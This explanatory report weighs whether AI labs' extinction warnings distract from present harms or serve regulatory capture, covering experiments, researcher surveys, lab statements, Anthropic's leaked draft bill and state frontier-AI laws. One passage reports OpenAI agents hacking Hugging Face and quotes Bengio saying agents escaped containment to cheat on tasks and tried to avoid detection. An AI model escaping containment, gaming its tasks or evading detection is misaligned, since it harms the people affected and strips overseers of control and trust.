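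Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. They then asked participants whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

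The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Mostly they did not:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
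|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one effect in the table, the 0.18 rise in the first study, was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. The 0.42 drop, which is the best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed the usual cutoff (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third study. People in that study also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

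Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They tell us much less about politics. Participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a committee chair with ten hearing dates has to choose between topics. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following three years of news coverage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", and the title of Hoes and Gilardi's own paper is almost as sweeping. Hoes was more careful in comments published by the University of Zurich, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense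 of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when they dealt with nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. The paper also states that campaigns about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. A defender of the labs could say that such a weak message would make a bad distraction. A critic could answer that a company might prefer a danger that alarms officials but not voters.

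### What lawmakers and labs spent their attention on

The policy record gives only limited support to the claim that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction warnings, dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in Britain, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Bletchley summit is a better example for the critics, and civil society groups protested about its priorities in an open letter. But nobody knows how many of the stalled bills in Congress would have passed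 if the labs had not mentioned extinction.

*AI Safety* (2024) finds signs of crowding out in the EU's AI Act. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared beside words like "health" and "fundamental rights". By December 2023 the wording had moved towards the safety of AI systems, and the paper concludes that harm to people had arguably become less of a priority. But ChatGPT appeared between those dates, so legislators had a new kind of product to write about. The Act they adopted in 2024 still has rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing, which makes the change in vocabulary weak evidence of crowding out.

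Evidence on the media is more limited. Hoes and Gilardi cite research by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins that links alarmist coverage in British headlines to existential themes. This research shows what the alarming stories were about, but not which stories editors dropped to make room for them.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the labs' own technical reports on seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to various risks. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the beginning, and remained one as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons gained attention over the last two years. The reports instead largely neglected addiction to chatbots and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

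Academic papers showed much the same pattern. Chalkidis and Søgaard found ten papers on cognitive and mental health threats among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. They suggest several causes, including commercial incentives and the industry's influence over university research. A keyword search can't show whether a lab did anything about a problem it mentioned. Still, a company that wants people to use its chatbot more has an obvious reason to avoid the subject of addiction, and would even if nobody had ever worried about extinction. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) find a comparable gap around jobs and wages, and ask for workers and others to have a role in policy so that companies do not capture it.

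The Senate negotiations to trade stricter rules on catastrophic risk for preemption of state laws may yet produce the clearest case of crowding out. If the final text overrode state protections against present harms, such as biased hiring software, a law on catastrophic risk would have replaced them. The critics would have much less to complain about if it overrode only state rules on frontier models.

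### Can the same rules address both?

The usual reply to the ethics critics is that governments can deal with both present and future dangers. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in response why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and the connections between them. Many proposals would serve both camps. An outside auditor could test a model for racial bias and for whether it helps users build weapons, and a regulator investigating either problem would want to know how the company trained the model.

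The Stochastic Parrots statement on the pause letter endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but rejected the letter itself. It objected to the picture of "powerful digital minds" that came with the recommendations. That picture affects which systems a law covers. A compute threshold high enough to single out frontier models would miss a tenant-screening program that uses little compute, even if the program wrongly turned away many families. Safety and ethics proposals therefore overlap on audits and disclosure, but only if legislators apply these requirements to ordinary products as well as the largest models.

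Brian Merchant, a technology and labour journalist, has wavered on how useful the fear of extinction is. On 12 September 2026, in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, he rejected the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but thought the idea might help fuel the movement against big technology companies. People who rarely discussed AI had been asking him about extinction that week, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Twelve days later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, he thought the narrative was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

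In October, Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, urged readers to reject all of the companies' plans for governing AI, and called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "a bad joke, and a remarkably self-serving one". He allowed for a more generous reading, in which people with genuine concerns about their own technology want the government to be able to step in. His central objection is to companies writing their own laws, and it would apply equally to a bill on hiring discrimination. It also doesn't require the extinction risk to be imaginary, since someone who thinks the risk is high has even more reason to want someone outside the labs to write the rules.

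## The defence offered by the labs and by independent scientists

Many of the labs' critics treat the danger as a pretext. The labs and their defenders answer that the warnings are sincere and should be judged on the evidence. They point out that the labs' founders voiced these fears before they had products to protect, that scientists outside the labs share them, and that most of the largest technology companies don't give such warnings.

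### What the founders said early on

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the line alongside similar ones from Musk and Amodei. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Altman says an AI is less likely to hate humans than to be indifferent to them and wipe them out while using their resources for some other goal. In June 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

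Musk was worried about AI by 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited him to a meeting that year to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. At that time, at least one large technology company thought talk of extinction was bad for business.

The LessWrong essay *reverse regulatory capture* proposes testing people's sincerity by looking at what they said before they had a profit motive and whether it changed sharply when their interests did. Altman does well on the first half of this test and badly on the second. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed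 out in December 2024 that Altman's warnings had softened as OpenAI came closer to profitability and Altman to power. Amodei had also changed his emphasis, with a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go.

Lovely argues that the founders' fears were genuine, but that investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation later made them awkward to express. A harsher explanation is that warning of danger helped a new lab attract money and talented researchers, and that Altman stopped once he no longer needed to. Both explanations fit the dates equally well. Either way, the softer warnings are a problem for the charge that OpenAI stoked fear to create barriers to competitors, since it had far more to protect from them in 2024 than in 2015.

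### Scientists outside the labs

Hinton, who left Google, and Bengio, who has made his career in universities, are the usual examples of people who share the fear but have no lab to protect. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent in 2023. In October 2026 both men joined 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international AI regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

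Hinton's and LeCun's figures for the probability of AI "doom" are personal estimates, not measurements. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Hinton at 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 10 to 20 percent, LeCun below 0.01 percent and several other people above 80 percent. The latter also warns that people mean different things by "doom", from extinction to a permanent loss of power.

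A scientist with no lab to protect can still have a stake. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. Fortune (2025) reported that it began with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute. Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million. LawZero has no shareholders, but it will find money more easily if governments share Bengio's fears.

Bengio's account of his earlier views is harder to explain by self-interest. He says he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. His interest in the field made him less alarmed, the opposite of the effect that most discussions of motive in AI assume.

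### A survey of the field

A few famous scientists may not represent their profession. The best-documented evidence on AI researchers in general is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used it as the benchmark for researchers' views.

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that wording gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised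 the mean. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that, depending on the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

Only 15 percent of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually anxious about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that they were. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent. Researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5 percent, so concern about AI doesn't seem to depend on working for a company that might gain from it.

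The answer from people who had barely considered the subject makes it unlikely that committed activists produced the result, but it also means that many of the estimates had little analysis behind them. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, calls them rough guesses. She thinks their main value is to refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

The wording of survey questions matters too. When a University College London survey asked AI researchers an open-ended question about what concerned them, they tended to mention misinformation, job losses and surveillance. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that asking for the probability of extinction steers people towards extreme outcomes. That may be so, but the two results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance of a future catastrophe may still name misinformation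 first, because it is already happening.

When a newer survey asked AI researchers about policy, more than half of those who took part wanted to slow or stop frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026).

### What the largest technology companies say

If fear of extinction from AI helped big technology companies, we would expect their leaders to spread it. In his December 2024 review, Lovely found that among the heads of the most valuable ones, only Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence.

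Nadella told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Apple's Tim Cook called for regulation but avoided the question about extinction. Google's Sundar Pichai was a partial exception, since he told CBS that humanity might someday lose control of the technology.

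This is good evidence against the idea that extinction talk is a public relations campaign by big technology companies as a group. It is weaker evidence against the claim that some labs use such talk to win rules that keep out competitors. Licensing could hurt both Meta and Nvidia, so a critic would expect their leaders to play down the danger. Microsoft is harder for critics to explain. It had invested billions in OpenAI and would have shared in any protection from competitors, yet its chief executive did not join the warnings.

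By 2026 the lab leaders had become more outspoken again. At the World Economic Forum that January, Amodei and Hassabis both favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In September, several AI chief executives called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Altman and Amodei also addressed the UN Security Council that month. Huang and Zuckerberg, meanwhile, had spent the summer arguing for open models. It is hard to infer Altman's private beliefs from his return to his old theme, since by then he faced both better evidence of danger and much more public pressure.

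Lab employees may be better witnesses than their chief executives. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down for the press. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that others had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One of them, Drake Thomas, said he would give up his equity for a 1 percent higher chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public.

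In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified. He vouched in particular for Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Benton wrote that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost ten years and had started long before language models made money.

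### Sincerity, convenience and truth

All this makes it hard to argue that the fear is mostly an act. The labs could still be guilty of capture, because people can sincerely hold a belief that benefits them.

The head of a lab can be sincere about the risks of AI and still be biased in choosing a remedy. Suppose he believes that AI might kill everyone, and sees two laws that would reduce the risk equally. One would restrict open-weight models, and the other would limit how fast his company can train new models. He and most of the people he talks to at work will probably find the argument for restricting open models more persuasive, because none of them would lose by it. If Congress took his advice, the law would protect his company from competition, even though he had told no lies about the danger.

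The philosopher Thomas Metcalf accepts that researchers, politicians and the public want AI safety rules, but urges caution. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he thinks AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold much of the power. He examines the injustices that captured safety rules could cause, including barriers to smaller developers, and criticises existing proposals for preventing them. His argument does not assume that anyone calling for safety rules is insincere. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also treats safety advocates as sincere, casting them as Yandle's "Baptists".

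A company can be right about a danger even if it profits from warning people. A smoke alarm company profits from the fear of fire, but its profits don't show whether a house will burn down. The labs warned for years that people might lose control of AI systems, while they sold more and more capable ones. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. These incidents fall far short of human extinction, but they bear out part of the warning, and knowing the companies' commercial motives did not help predict them.

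The accusers also have interests at stake. *Reverse regulatory capture* points out that companies that dislike regulation can allege capture to prevent it, and calls for equal scepticism towards both sides. Andreessen and Huang would both gain if governments ignored the warnings, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them.

### Bengio's call to leave the labs

The defence relies heavily on Bengio, one of the labs' harsher critics. On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that Altman and Amodei had given speeches at the UN very similar to his own, but that they and Hassabis had not done enough about a risk they often discussed. He thought safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes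 conflicted with the goal of shipping the next model.

Bengio also rejected the reasons the labs give for continuing. They argue that China must not be the first to build AI that improves itself, and each American company claims that only it would use such a system morally. Bengio replied that neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. The claim that one's own company is the responsible one is a convenient belief, since it lets people keep building a technology they fear.

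Sacks had noticed the same gap between words and conduct, and took it as a reason to dismiss the labs' requests for help in slowing down. Bengio thinks that the danger is real and that the companies are failing to act on it. His support helps the labs answer the charge that they invented the risk, but not the charge that they can't be trusted to manage it.

Bengio has an interest in the matter too. He told readers that groups like LawZero lack "time, and people like you", but acknowledged that lab staff have information and resources that outsiders don't. A large exodus of staff could also affect regulation, because governments would still depend on the labs for technical advice but would get it from the people who were least worried.

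## The view that labs capture policy by weakening rules

A lab can believe its own warnings and still prefer rules that won't delay its next model. AI policy professionals seem to worry about this more than about the licensing barriers that Andreessen and Sacks describe. The best evidence is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues' 2024 interview study of industry influence in the United States.

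### What policy experts fear

Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. He spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four organisations in Europe and Britain. He did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

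The study defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition is looser than Carpenter and Moss's test because it doesn't require proof of intent. It covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict.

Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak regulation or none. Their examples included an exemption written for particular companies, duties placed on the businesses that use a model rather than on its developer, and a law that leaves companies to regulate themselves. One European interviewee said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by broadening its open-source exemption and raising the compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. This interviewee saw a broad open-source exemption as a means of capture, whereas LeCun and Ng would see it as protection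 against capture.

Wei also showed the interviewees a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. They most often named these six:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies take part directly in making policy | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
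| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to people with prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence the press, which then influences policymakers | 7 |

The numbers reflect what experts thought was happening, and a list they were shown may have prompted some of their answers. Seventeen interviews is a small sample, and the researchers recruited some participants through people they knew. The researchers argue that interviews are still the right method because most information about industry influence is private.

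The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest is. They named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Two of these experts could therefore agree on what a company had done and still disagree about whether it was capture.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate continues. They also question the sincerity of some accusers, citing Andreessen and LeCun among those whose accusations seem to serve their own companies.

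### Evidence on the channels

Later research has tested one of these channels fairly directly. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, as Wagner's theory of information capture suggests, their comments on proposed rules should contain a lot of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on AI submitted to ten federal agencies and used a language model to extract the sources cited. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

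Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. But a citation count misses claims that a lab makes from knowledge of its own models without citing a source. Earlier research by Susan Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so officials may give business comments more weight even when they cite fewer sources.

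Private contact leaves fewer records. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense. They met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, which wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. The trip shows that these companies had access to the people writing the bill, but showing influence would require finding a clause that changed afterwards.

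Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* likens the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News stories show the range of tactics well, but they are weak evidence of whether the tactics worked.

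State legislation better fits the version of the capture charge in which labs weaken rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators might have copied industry practice because it was workable, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of capture.

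Amodei gave an insider's explanation for this in early December 2026, in a long X post replying to a safety advocate. A full Chinese translation appeared in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that California's SB 1047 was almost certain to be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral about it, and that all the large companies, among which he did not yet count Anthropic, hated it. SB 53's author later had to compromise until at least one large company besides Anthropic would stay neutral. If Amodei is right, the big companies had something close to a veto over AI safety law in California. His account strongly supports the weak-rules version, though he has an interest in contrasting his company with its competitors.

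### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

Safety advocates accused Anthropic of seeking weak rules after 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

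Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in the House in July. The act grew out of their June discussion draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a legal think tank, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had moved her to join him. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the June draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

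People worried about AI disagreed about that draft. The LessWrong essay *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn’t Introduced Yet* rated it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far, while the safety group quoted in Roll Call thought it did too little. Anthropic's draft therefore compared poorly with a bill whose first version some safety advocates had already found too weak.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the two bills on these points:

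| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of frontier labs | Required | Required |
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators certify themselves | Evaluators need a licence and must meet standards |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly preempted, except areas such as child safety | Much the same |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed | Not removed |
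| Security, loss of containment and automated AI research | Better provisions | Weaker provisions |

The last row counts against reading the draft as simply favoring Anthropic. The duties in that row would have applied to the company's own work, because it is automating its research and has a great deal to secure.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. The lab could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

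The rule about fees does little to prevent this. Suppose one evaluator wants three months and access to a lab's internal records, while another will finish in two weeks with less access. The lab can hire the second and pay it the same fee whatever it finds. Both evaluators know that the lab is likely to choose the less demanding one again next year. A licence would help if the licensing body set a minimum standard for the work and could remove evaluators who fell below it.

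The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had taken the threshold directly from California law.

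California's SB 53, however, is a transparency law, so a high threshold there limits what developers have to disclose. In the draft, a high threshold would have limited when the government could stop a model. The word "imminent" may have been a bigger obstacle than either number. In a hypothetical case, officials might see a 3 percent chance of a model escaping control and doing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $3 billion, three times the threshold, but a judge could easily decide that a 3 percent chance of something happening at an unknown date is not imminent.

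Mowshowitz thought the complaints about high thresholds had always been valid. The thresholds were a compromise between the industry and people worried about AI, and he argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had since changed the balance of power between them.

**The court petition.** To block a model, the government would have had to go through several steps:

1. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
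2. Commerce would prepare its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings.
3. Commerce would petition a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to either of them.
4. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Commerce's case would be almost entirely about that harm, so a judge would hear about it anyway, but an instruction to consider only the downsides of blocking the model would still help the lab's lawyers.

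The second step may be the hardest. Mowshowitz noted that the evaluator, which the lab chooses, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would then have to build a separate case about a model it had few other ways to examine.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, so the AI ethics critics have less to object to than they would in a broader preemption clause.

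The FRONTIER Act would preempt much the same laws as Anthropic's draft, but critics objected more to what the draft offered in return. The draft also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only another act of Congress could have made the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI labs, said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

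### Anthropic's answers

Cimino replied within days that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's framework written as a bill. He also said that since 2024 Anthropic had supported preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was not such a standard. Cimino agreed that the preemption language needed rewriting to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

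Cimino wanted courts to be able to block models as quickly as they can act in workplace emergencies, with safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He noted that even workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He would let officials take a model down immediately and have the company challenge the decision quickly in court.

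Anthropic has reason to fear government abuse. The government had already used export controls to take down its Fable 5 model, in what Mowshowitz called a "terrible ad hoc fashion". Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company protecting itself after being targeted by "a capricious executive branch". But Cimino said the new court procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the government could still have used export controls against Anthropic under the draft, and officials in a hurry would presumably have done that instead of going to court.

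Amodei argued in his December post that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never have to develop a rigorous process, and so may become lax about what it approves. An agency that has to justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter in practice. This is plausible, and a good reason for courts to review blocking decisions. It is a weaker defense of the draft, because officials would also have to justify their decisions under Mowshowitz's plan, although only after the model was taken down. The choice between the two plans depends mostly on which mistake is worse. A company whose model is wrongly blocked loses some weeks of sales, while the public bears the damage if a dangerous model stays available during the court case.

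Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had been wrong to make the text look like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He had told his staff to go ahead with the draft but had not read it, because it was not part of a major push to pass a law. By contrast, he had spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047 and had written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments.

Amodei's account weakens the claim that the preemption clause was his personal plan. It does less to defend the company, whose employees wrote the text and showed it to Congress. It is also hard to reconcile with the October statement that Congress should act on the policies in "this bill", since he now says the text was not even a first draft of what AI safety law should look like. The clause may have been an honest drafting error, but Anthropic could also have erred by overriding too little state law,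 and the error it made suited a company facing stricter state laws.

In the post, Amodei made a commitment that outsiders can check: Anthropic would support or seek to amend state and federal bills according to the five measures in his November essay, which include compulsory audits and safety-based limits on the pace of development. He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to pass stricter ones. Large AI companies would then lose much of what a national law offers them, which is relief from state rules.

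### What the draft does to the barrier version

Amodei wrote that he had read public choice economics, the field that includes Stigler's theory, while working on SB 1047. He concluded that regulatory capture is real in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation made almost no sense. His company's draft bill supports him against the accusation that labs want rules that shut out competitors. A firm with that aim would ask for expensive audits and for government approval before release. Anthropic's draft had self-certified evaluators, who would probably compete on price, and it let companies release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop them. Under Salop and Scheffman's reasoning, a rule this cheap to comply with would do little to raise competitors' costs.

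The draft gave Commerce no power to tighten the requirements over time. Sacks could argue that it was only a first step, and that Anthropic would get stricter rules once a federal system existed. This is unlikely, because a company with that plan would want a regulator that could tighten the requirements.

A weak national rule can still serve an established lab. It would replace several state laws with one and could prevent stricter ones, which Hashim thought were imminent. It would also let the lab tell customers that it had passed an evaluation required by federal law. Smaller developers would share some of these benefits, so the draft looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture than an attempt to exclude competitors. Congress has not adopted the draft, so it is still only an attempt at capture.

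Safety advocates want Congress to license evaluators strictly, but this could revive the worry that regulation creates barriers to entry for smaller companies. There would probably be few licensed evaluators at first, and the largest labs could book them far in advance. A start-up with a new frontier model might then have to wait for its evaluation, even though only evaluators would need a license.

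## Whether the proposed rules burden small rivals or the leading labs

Whether a safety rule protects the leading labs depends mostly on who has to obey it. In the invented example of a newcomer deciding whether to enter the market, a duty that applied to everyone kept the newcomer out, but the same duty with an exemption for newcomers cost the incumbent money. The state laws that safety advocates and some labs have backed contain such exemptions, while the EU AI Act mostly does not.

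### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same two thresholds. So does Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

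The EU AI Act has no revenue test. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed the same computing figure in its *Advanced AI Framework*, but the rules would apply only to developers that also passed a financial threshold.

The 2023 licensing proposals were much vaguer. Altman gave no figure for the threshold at which a developer would need a licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required licences for general-purpose models as advanced as GPT-4 and for models with high-risk uses such as face recognition. Small firms sell face recognition, so the senators' plan would have affected more of them than Altman's.

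| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Largest penalty | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal (2023) | Developers above a level of capability or computing, with no figure given | Licence, tests before release, outside audits | Loss of the licence | Lighter rules only below the line |
| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure and document the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Exemption from documentation ends at the threshold |
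| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No exemption |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours, register, and help pay for the regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No exemption, except for university research |
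| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No exemption |
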